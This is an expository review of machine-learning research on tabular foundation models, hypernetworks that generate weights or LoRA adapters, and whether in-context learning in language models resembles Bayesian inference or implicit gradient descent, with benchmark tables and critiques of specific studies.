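For years, the usual choice for making predictions from tables was gradient-boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are common implementations.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative comparison by researchers outside the development teams. It tests how well models predict which borrowers will default, using 14 datasets, and what share of a loan the lender will lose, using another seven. The researchers gave conventional methods, such as CatBoost, 20 rounds of tuning and ran TabPFN and TabICL with their default settings. For defaults, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.764, TabICLv2 0.760 and CatBoost 0.750, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. For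 losses, TabPFN-3 explained 53.7% of the variance and CatBoost 48.7%.

A second experiment, in which CatBoost also used default settings, varied the size of the dataset.

| Task and measure | Rows | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, AUC | 750 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| Defaults, AUC | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| Losses, share of variance explained | 130 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.325 |
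| Losses, share of variance explained | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.550 |

The lead shrinks with more data, as expected if it comes from a useful prior. But TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost unbiased. This matters little for ranking loan applicants, but a bank using the forecasts to estimate total losses would have to correct them first.

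Results from other tests are mixed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. TabPFN also averaged higher on eight kinds of corrupted or transformed data, though one of these differences could be due to chance. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 predicted diabetes and heart disease better than XGBoost, but did worse on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

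The size of the dataset explains part of this variation. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. On half of them, a tabular foundation model (a pretrained model such as TabPFN or TabICL) clearly did best, and on another 20%, one matched the best conventional model. The foundation models tended to do worse on datasets with more than 100,000 labelled rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the labelled rows. Developers of TabPFN and TabICLv2 helped write the paper, and they had no obvious motive to exaggerate these weaknesses.

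*TabPFN-3* and *Beyond IID* report conflicting results for large tables. *TabPFN-3*, the developers' own paper, reports that on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, the model beat trees that had eight hours of tuning. On the 22 large datasets in *Beyond IID*, it fell far behind tuned conventional models. *Beyond IID* is probably the better guide because it is broader, and because the developers chose their 13 datasets and limited them to 200 features.

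Prior Labs reports that version 3.5 ranks first overall on a reduced form of the same benchmark. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets, although version 3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered data with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs, which developed the model, took these measurements itself and handled some grouped datasets slightly differently from the standard procedure.

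Speed is a clearer advantage. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), a study of materials such as explosives, reports that TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

### Evidence for general learning

TabPFN-3's training tasks included no real loan or patient data, yet its predictions for borrowers improved with more labelled rows. This fits Kirsch and colleagues' description of general learning, and it is stronger evidence than their scrambled images because the new tasks come from the real world.

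The Bayesian account explains only part of this success. It identifies the best forecast for tables from the synthetic generator, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecast will be accurate on a bank's records. Nobody has derived how closely tables generated from random causal graphs must resemble real ones for the forecasts to remain accurate. The underpredicted defaults illustrate the difficulty, since even an exact Bayesian forecast is guaranteed to be unbiased only on average over its own prior.

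The changes in version 3.5 also fit the account. The developers added more synthetic tables with grouped rows and many features, and accuracy on such data improved. But they also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so the new tables may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, a half-depth version of TabPFN-3 stayed within 0.003 of the full 24-layer model's score on eight medical datasets. This is evidence against a long chain of steps inside the network, because halving the depth should hurt performance more if every layer carried out an essential step of an iterative solver. The later layers could still be making small refinements, as the last steps of gradient descent do when it is close to converging.

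### Generating a complete predictor

A hypernetwork can read the same kind of dataset and output a predictor instead of predictions. *MotherNet* (2023) describes a transformer, modelled on TabPFN, that condenses a labelled table into a vector and expands it into the weights of an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units. In meta-training, the MLP labels rows held out from the transformer's input, and backpropagation carries the error through the MLP into the transformer. The paper describes the resulting MLPs as competitive with tuned baselines.

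Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, did the same for puzzles from ARC-1D. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured strips, and the solver has to infer the rule that links the strips in each pair, such as "mirror the pattern", and apply it to a new strip. Their hypernetwork has about 10,000 weights. It reads the three pairs and outputs 1,204 of the 1,398 weights of a three-layer transformer. The transformer shares the other 194 with the hypernetwork. The training loss covers the three pairs and a fourth, so the generated network is trained to reproduce the examples and to handle a new strip.

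The last step of the hypernetwork multiplies eight numbers by a fixed matrix, so all the networks it can generate lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. Eight dimensions are enough for the 14 rules in the experiment if the hypernetwork also receives a label for the rule. The generated networks solved 93.0% of new puzzles with the label and 57.4% without it. Fehr and Torr also generated a network from one puzzle and applied it to other puzzles with the same rule. The network did almost as well on those puzzles as on its own, so its weights encode a reusable rule.

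The hypernetwork generalised poorly to new rules. When Fehr and Torr left out one rule at a time, the version without labels solved 9.1% of the puzzles for the missing rule. Three quarters of those solutions were for a single rule, copying a pattern, which closely resembles one of the remaining 13. It solved none of the puzzles for ten of the rules. On puzzles that combined two known rules, its accuracy was 1.0%. Adding the label made both results worse, presumably because the hypernetwork relied on it instead of inferring the rule from the examples. With so few training rules, even the version without labels does something like what Kirsch and colleagues call task identification. Their transformers needed thousands of tasks to get beyond that.

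### Turning a document into an adapter

Generating all the weights of a language model would be impractical, so several groups generate a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + αBA

where α is a scale factor, A has only r rows and B only r columns. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank r = 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

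Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork with 309 million weights to turn a document into an adapter for Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights. Gemma first reads the document. At each layer, the hypernetwork then uses attention to condense the activations into eight vectors, and converts each vector into a row of A and a column of B. The weights of Gemma itself stay fixed. Training minimises

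KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x) )

averaged over many documents c and questions x. The first distribution is Gemma's answer with the document in its prompt, and the second is its answer with only the adapter. Since the adapter doesn't depend on the question, it has to serve all questions about the document, unlike the rank-one patches of Dherin and colleagues.

For long documents, the hypernetwork processes one piece at a time and stacks the resulting adapters. In one test, the document hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. Trained on inputs of at most 256 tokens, the method recovered the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens. Gemma's own accuracy fell sharply beyond its 8,000-token limit. With a 128,000-token document, keeping the text in the prompt took over 12 GB of extra memory, while the adapter took less than 50 MB.

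Ordinary documents are harder because any of their facts might matter. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score that Gemma achieved with the passage in its prompt. It also beat conventional adapters trained separately on each passage with a limited budget, and produced each adapter in under a second.

SHINE and CLIK are two later generators. SHINE appends learned "memory" tokens to the document and generates the adapter from their activations. CLIK combines the activations of all layers and generates the whole adapter jointly, with attention between its parts. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), who developed CLIK, retrained SHINE and the earlier generator for a comparison in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. All three used the same language model (Qwen3, with 4 billion weights) and the same training texts, and generated adapters of the same size.

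The table shows resource use for documents of 2,048 tokens and accuracy on six question-answering datasets. Accuracy is the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and penalises both missing and extra words. The CLIK-B version generates only one of the factors for each document and shares the others between documents.

| Method | Preparation | Stored per document | Delay per further question | F1 |
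|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt, read every time | none | text only | 185 ms | 50.4 |
| Document in the prompt, with cached keys and values | 182 ms | 288 MiB | 3.7 ms | 50.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 282 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 259 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 21.2 |
| CLIK | 427 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 204 ms | 2.8 MiB | 3.3 ms | 26.4 |

Without the document, the model's average F1 was 16.8, higher than with Doc-to-LoRA, mostly because F1 penalizes extra words. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 79% of the correct words, but only 20% of their words were correct. The original Doc-to-LoRA was also trained on SQuAD and similar datasets, which Zhong and colleagues left out of their training, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

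A better test of what the adapters contain used two copies of a passage that differed in a single invented fact. The model answered correctly for both copies in 88.6% of cases with the passage in its prompt, 56.3% with an adapter from CLIK, 34.9% with one from SHINE and 22.8% with one from Doc-to-LoRA. With neither the passage nor an adapter, it never answered correctly for both. The adapters therefore store particular facts, but they lose many of them.

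### Keeping the examples or generating weights

A cache saves the model from reading the examples again, with no loss of accuracy and, as the table shows, almost the same delay per question as generated weights. Avoiding this rereading is a common argument for generated weights, but it isn't a reason to prefer them over a cache.

The advantage of an adapter is its small size, which matters when a server handles many documents at once. With 32 requests about different documents, CLIK needed 13.6 GB of memory, compared with 19.2 GB for cached prompts, and generated text about 60% faster. A CLIK adapter takes up as much space as the cache for 288 tokens, so for documents shorter than that, the cache is both smaller and more accurate.

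The difference in size is larger for tables. TabPFN-3 needs a cache of about 7 GiB for a million rows, for each of its eight passes. An MLP of the kind that MotherNet generates, with 100 inputs and ten classes, has about 320,000 weights and takes up 1.3 MB. Neither its size nor the computation per prediction depends on the number of rows in the table, whereas TabPFN compares every new row with all the labelled ones. Even so, on powerful hardware and with a cache for 50,000 labelled rows, TabPFN-3 needs at most a few milliseconds per row. If this is too slow, its developers offer to train an MLP or a set of trees to imitate it on a particular dataset. They say the copy keeps most of the accuracy, but making it requires separate training, which MotherNet avoids.

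Adapters seem to lose accuracy on documents because it is hard to learn to write facts into weights so that the model can use them. A lack of space probably isn't the cause. A CLIK adapter is thousands of times larger than a text of 2,048 tokens, which fills about 10 kilobytes, and CLIK-B generates 14 times fewer numbers than CLIK but loses only 3.6 points of F1. By contrast, when Zhong and colleagues removed the attention between parts of the adapter but kept the sizes of the generator and the adapter about the same, F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4. Mittal and colleagues also attributed the poor results of their explicit models to training.

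Having to serve every question is also a disadvantage for an adapter. SnapKV, a method that keeps only the most relevant part of the cache, scored 39.4 with 36 MiB, slightly less space than a CLIK adapter. But it chooses that part separately for each question, so a further question takes 186 ms. The adapters fell furthest behind the model with the document in its prompt on questions whose answers combine several facts. On HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, CLIK scored 28.7, compared with 65.2 for that model.

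Like other parametric models, these generators satisfy the strong claim by construction. Their results show that one forward pass can produce reusable parameters even for a large language model. But the generators needed extensive training of their own, about 39,000 GPU-hours for CLIK, so the results don't show that an ordinary language model forms such parameters when it reads a prompt.

Generated weights are also hard to update. Zhong and colleagues tried to revise an adapter after each turn of a conversation without rereading the document, and F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. One reason is that many pairs of factors have the same product BA, so the individual numbers in an adapter have no fixed meaning. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had more success combining documents by merging the hypernetwork's internal vectors for them and generating a single adapter from the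 result. This consistently worked better than merging finished adapters. *Latent Merger* also found that generated adapters for different documents resemble each other much more than fine-tuned ones do. In CLIK, most of the weight changes are nearly the same for every document, and the differences are concentrated in one factor of one matrix per layer, which is the factor that CLIK-B generates.

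## Whether the account holds for language models trained on text

The theorems and most of the experiments so far concern networks trained on sequences of labelled examples. Language models learn to predict ordinary text, which seldom has this form. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, describe two differences. A meta-trained network is usually tested on the narrow family of tasks it was trained on, whereas the tasks in a language model's prompts have no such simple relation to its training text. A meta-trained network can also rely on a fixed format, because all its training sequences consist of labelled pairs and a query.

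The constructions of gradient descent show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training on text produces them. The Bayesian account has a similar gap, because the optimal predictor it describes is optimal for the training text, and a prompt made of unrelated examples is not typical of that text.

### How text could teach in-context learning

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats documents as tasks. Each document has a hidden concept, such as the typical pattern of a biography, which determines what text tends to come next. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the document's opening. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then names Marie Curie, the model can infer the concept in the same way and continue with "Polish".

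Xie and colleagues represent each concept as a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the tokens. A model that fits the text perfectly then predicts

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, D, c) p(c | x, D) dc

where c is the concept. This has the same form as the posterior predictive distribution, with concepts in place of tasks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses one such formula for both the style of a text and the weights of a linear regression.

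The difficulty is that prompts contain unlikely transitions. A biography usually goes from a nationality to an occupation, not to another person's name. Each example therefore provides evidence for the right concept, while the jumps between examples can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues prove that the evidence wins if, for every wrong concept,

Σⱼ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the tokens of one example, and KLⱼ measures how much the two concepts' predictions differ at token j. The terms on the right bound the error from the start of each example and from the delimiter between examples. Suppose each token contributes 0.5 on average and the error terms add up to 2. Examples then need more than four tokens for the sum to exceed them, and with ten tokens, each example reduces the odds of a wrong concept by a factor of about 20 or more on average.

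Both input tokens and labels count towards the sum, so a model can recognise a concept partly from the inputs. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in the training text, that every transition between hidden states is possible under that concept, and that the delimiter isn't much more typical of one concept than another. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* cautions that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

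Xie and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. It didn't rise when all the documents had the same concept, when the transitions were random, or when the prompt used a concept that was absent from training. This is task identification in Kirsch and colleagues' sense. But five concepts are far fewer than the thousands of tasks that general learning required in other experiments, so the failure on new concepts is weak evidence about models trained on more varied text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some new concepts if it learned reusable operations, such as copying and reordering, and combined them with new content.

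In their experiments, transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted the artificial text equally well, but the 16-layer model learned more accurately from examples (84.7% against 81.2%). The theory can't explain this difference because it assumes a model that fits the text perfectly, and both models fit it imperfectly.

Other explanations attribute in-context learning to different properties of text. Shen and colleagues cite Hahn and Goyal, who point to the compositional structure of language, in which the same patterns recur with different content. They also cite Chan and colleagues, who in 2022 pointed to properties such as burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur several times close together. For example, a rare surname may appear ten times in one article and almost nowhere else, so using the earlier part of the article would help a model much more than storing facts about the name in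 its weights. Singh and colleagues' finding that many rare classes slowed the loss of in-context learning fits this explanation.

MetaICL, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the gap by meta-training a language model directly, fine-tuning it on many language tasks, each laid out as a prompt with examples. The meta-learning account then applies almost by definition, but MetaICL's success doesn't show what the model had learned from text alone.

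### Recognising a task or learning it

Xie and colleagues explain how a model could recognise a task from its training, an ability that *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls task retrieval. Learning an input-label rule that the model has never encountered, which the same paper calls task learning, is harder.

Researchers often distinguish recognising a task from learning a new rule by changing the labels in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues found that using random labels barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. This suggests that the models were mainly recognising the task, and it fits Xie and colleagues' point that inputs also carry information about the concept. However, random labels give the model no alternative rule to learn.

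Flipped labels do. If every positive review in the prompt has the label "negative" and vice versa, a model that only recognises the task will go on giving the usual labels, while a model that learns from the examples will reverse them. Studies from 2025 disagree about how well language models do this:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on a given text. These included models with little more than a billion weights, and some that don't rely on attention alone.
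- According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels for only 51.6% and 52.6% of the inputs on two sets of film reviews. This is close to chance, so the examples had disrupted the usual rule without teaching the reverse.
- In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did flip its labels for financial news, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.
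- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Prompting alone worked very poorly with flipped answers. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because some of the models that succeeded were also small. The number of examples may explain part of it. If a model starts with odds of a million to one against flipped labels, and each example triples the odds in favor of flipping, the model needs 13 examples before flipping becomes the more probable rule. With ten examples, the same model would appear unable to learn. Failure with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence against task learning, and the financial news result is what we would expect from a learner with a strong prior.

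Fang and colleagues instead replaced a share of the words in each input with other words of similar frequency. In the reversible version, a word always had the same replacement, so "school" might become "apple" everywhere. In the irreversible version, they drew a new replacement at every occurrence, which left no rule to learn. Both versions altered the same words, so a difference in accuracy should come from learning the replacements. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate models were on the reversible version when given 20 examples.

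| Dataset | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | OLMo (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains are small but mostly positive. On the Amazon reviews, Llama's gain rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate overall but didn't gain more from the reversible version.

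This is good evidence of some task learning, though the models needn't have deciphered the text. If "today" always replaces "love", a model can learn that "today" goes with positive reviews without working out what it stands for. The experiment also made learning easier by choosing, where possible, examples that contained the query's replaced words. Together with the flipped-label results, these results suggest that language models can learn new rules from a prompt, but less readily than they recognise familiar ones. Function vectors fit this pattern, since they mostly seem to select skills that a model already has.

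### The dispute over implicit fine-tuning

In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that transformers trained on sequence prediction learn in context by gradient-based optimisation of a loss built from the context, but their evidence came from small models trained on regression. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning in language models is a form of implicit fine-tuning.

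Their derivation removes the softmax, so the examples act as a change to the weights W₀ that the query text supplies, as in any linear attention layer:

(W₀ + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to its weights, each the product of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the values vᵢ as "meta-gradients". This is only an analogy, because their derivation doesn't show that the values are errors, whereas von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that made them errors.

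The case therefore depends on the experiments, which compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, using each example once and in the same order as in the prompt. They reported four similarities across six classification datasets:

- With prompting, the smaller model correctly answered 86% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. Some overlap is to be expected, since prompting gave an average accuracy of 75.5% anyway.
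- Prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. For random changes it was about 0.
- Fine-tuning made the attention scores more similar to those under prompting. For the smaller model, the similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.44.
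- Prompting and fine-tuning also resembled each other in how much attention they gave to the tokens of the examples.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the original output from the changed one. If prompting and fine-tuning change an original output z by adding unrelated random vectors r and r′, both perpendicular to z and √3 times as long, the differences after rescaling are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. Both contain the term −z, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though the changes are unrelated.

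Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling and applied the same idea to attention scores by comparing how the scores changed. They then repeated the test on a network with random weights, which can't learn from examples.

| Dataset | Change in attention outputs, trained / untrained | Change in attention scores, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
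| MR | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained model did clearly better than the untrained one on only one dataset, so the similarity is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The attention scores weaken Dai and colleagues' claim less, since the trained model did much better on SST5 and somewhat better on Subj.

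Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on earlier layers, whereas backpropagation changes each layer according to errors computed at the end of the network. They tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and learns only from its own prediction. This raised the average similarity of the changes in attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of the changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34, but these values are still low.

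Shen and colleagues raised other objections. One is that for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the key matrix in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be zeros, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because rotating the vectors inside a network turns sparse matrices into dense ones without changing what the network computes. Their objection about the step size is stronger, because the construction divides by the number of examples, and it is not obvious how fixed weights could do that for prompts of different lengths.

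Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while the predictions of language models depend on it. In tests on LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten different orders, prompting was more sensitive to order than gradient descent, including variants that process examples one at a time. The ten most probable next tokens also agreed more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and a fine-tuned model.

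These tests count against Dai and colleagues' claim, but less against the original hypothesis. As Deutch and colleagues note, "gradient descent" has two meanings here. Dai and colleagues mean descent on the language model's own loss, while von Oswald and colleagues mean that the network fits a much simpler model to the context. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, this simpler model exists only in the activations, so fine-tuning part of LLaMA's weights, as Shen and colleagues did, doesn't directly test for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of weights, and describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

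Later work hasn't restored support for the idea that language models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. Dherin and colleagues kept the softmax in their analysis of attention and proved that a prompt's effect can be written as a rank-one weight update. But their theorem also holds for untrained networks, so it doesn't show that models learn to fine-tune themselves. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas meta-trained gradient steps to imitate the effect of prompts, but the steps still didn't match real prompts.

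### Tests of Bayesian consistency

The most recent tests measure whether language models update their beliefs correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models a set of hypotheses, their prior probabilities and some evidence, and asked for the posterior. When they answered without reasoning first, models from different families and release years could not compute it accurately, even when a simple formula gave the answer. In reasoning mode, models typically used thousands of tokens to recheck a posterior that was already correct. Reasoning takes many forward passes, so answers produced this way aren't evidence about what a single pass computes. Stating a posterior is also a different skill from predicting the next label, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

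Coin flips test prediction more directly. In *BayesBench* (2026), models estimated the probability of heads over 100 flips of a biased coin. With 25 heads in 100 flips and all biases equally likely beforehand, the correct forecast is 26/102, or about 25%. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often moved too close to 0% or 100%.

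In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from poor priors. A strong prior belief in fair coins would explain why the smaller models stay near 50%. It can't explain why the larger ones are overconfident, because it would pull their forecasts towards 50%.

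Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. It checks the martingale property, which is that a Bayesian predictor's forecast stays the same on average when it updates on observations drawn from that forecast. A single gradient step broke this rule in the running example. For example, after 30 heads in 50 flips, the forecast for heads is 31/52. Another head would raise it to 32/53 and a tail would lower it to 31/53, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 31/52. If a language model is Bayesian, its average forecast should therefore stay the same when it extends a sequence with its own samples, however long the sequence becomes.

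Falck and colleagues gave this test to models released between 2020 and 2023. With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models passed when generating 25 more, but GPT-4 did not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. In the coin experiments, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be the reason.

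They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but there are two reasons to read this more narrowly. First, as they note, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Second, the test applies only to predictors that treat the data as exchangeable, and order matters in ordinary text. Under Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov models, an exact Bayesian predictor could fail the test because it would assign different probabilities to the same observation at different positions. The failures therefore show that the models didn't treat the prompt as a set of interchangeable observations, which rules out the simplest Bayesian account but not all of them.

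Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much predictive accuracy they lose as a result. They measure the loss as the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast and split it into the error that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over all orders of the examples and the extra error from using a single order. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5, and a model gives 0.4 for one order of the examples and 0.6 for the other. The average is exactly right, so the whole loss, about 0.03 bits per prediction, comes from using a single order.

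Chlon and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models with the Bayesian forecast on sequences of two or four symbols, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' forecasts to avoid infinite penalties. With 256 examples, the models were within 0.01 to 0.04 bits of the Bayesian forecast. On linear regression with one input, where the models had to predict the next digit, the smaller model's gap fell from 0.39 bits with 25 examples to 0.13 with 100.

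After 256 examples, the observed frequencies give almost the same forecast as Bayesian inference, so close agreement with the Bayesian forecast doesn't show that a model is Bayesian. Short prompts are more informative, and there the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies. But the observed frequencies are a weak competitor, because they assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet occurred. Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that adds one to every count, which is itself the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior. These comparisons show that the models allow sensibly for unseen symbols, but not that they compute a posterior.

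In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly, leaving its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning with a loss that penalises drift also removed most of it, without reducing accuracy.

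Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property requires stable averages, but that stable averages don't prove the property holds. A model that copied its own earlier answers would also produce stable averages. The result shows that violations can be temporary in ordinary question answering. Because the prompts contained no labelled examples, it doesn't show whether violations are also temporary when a model learns a task from its prompt.
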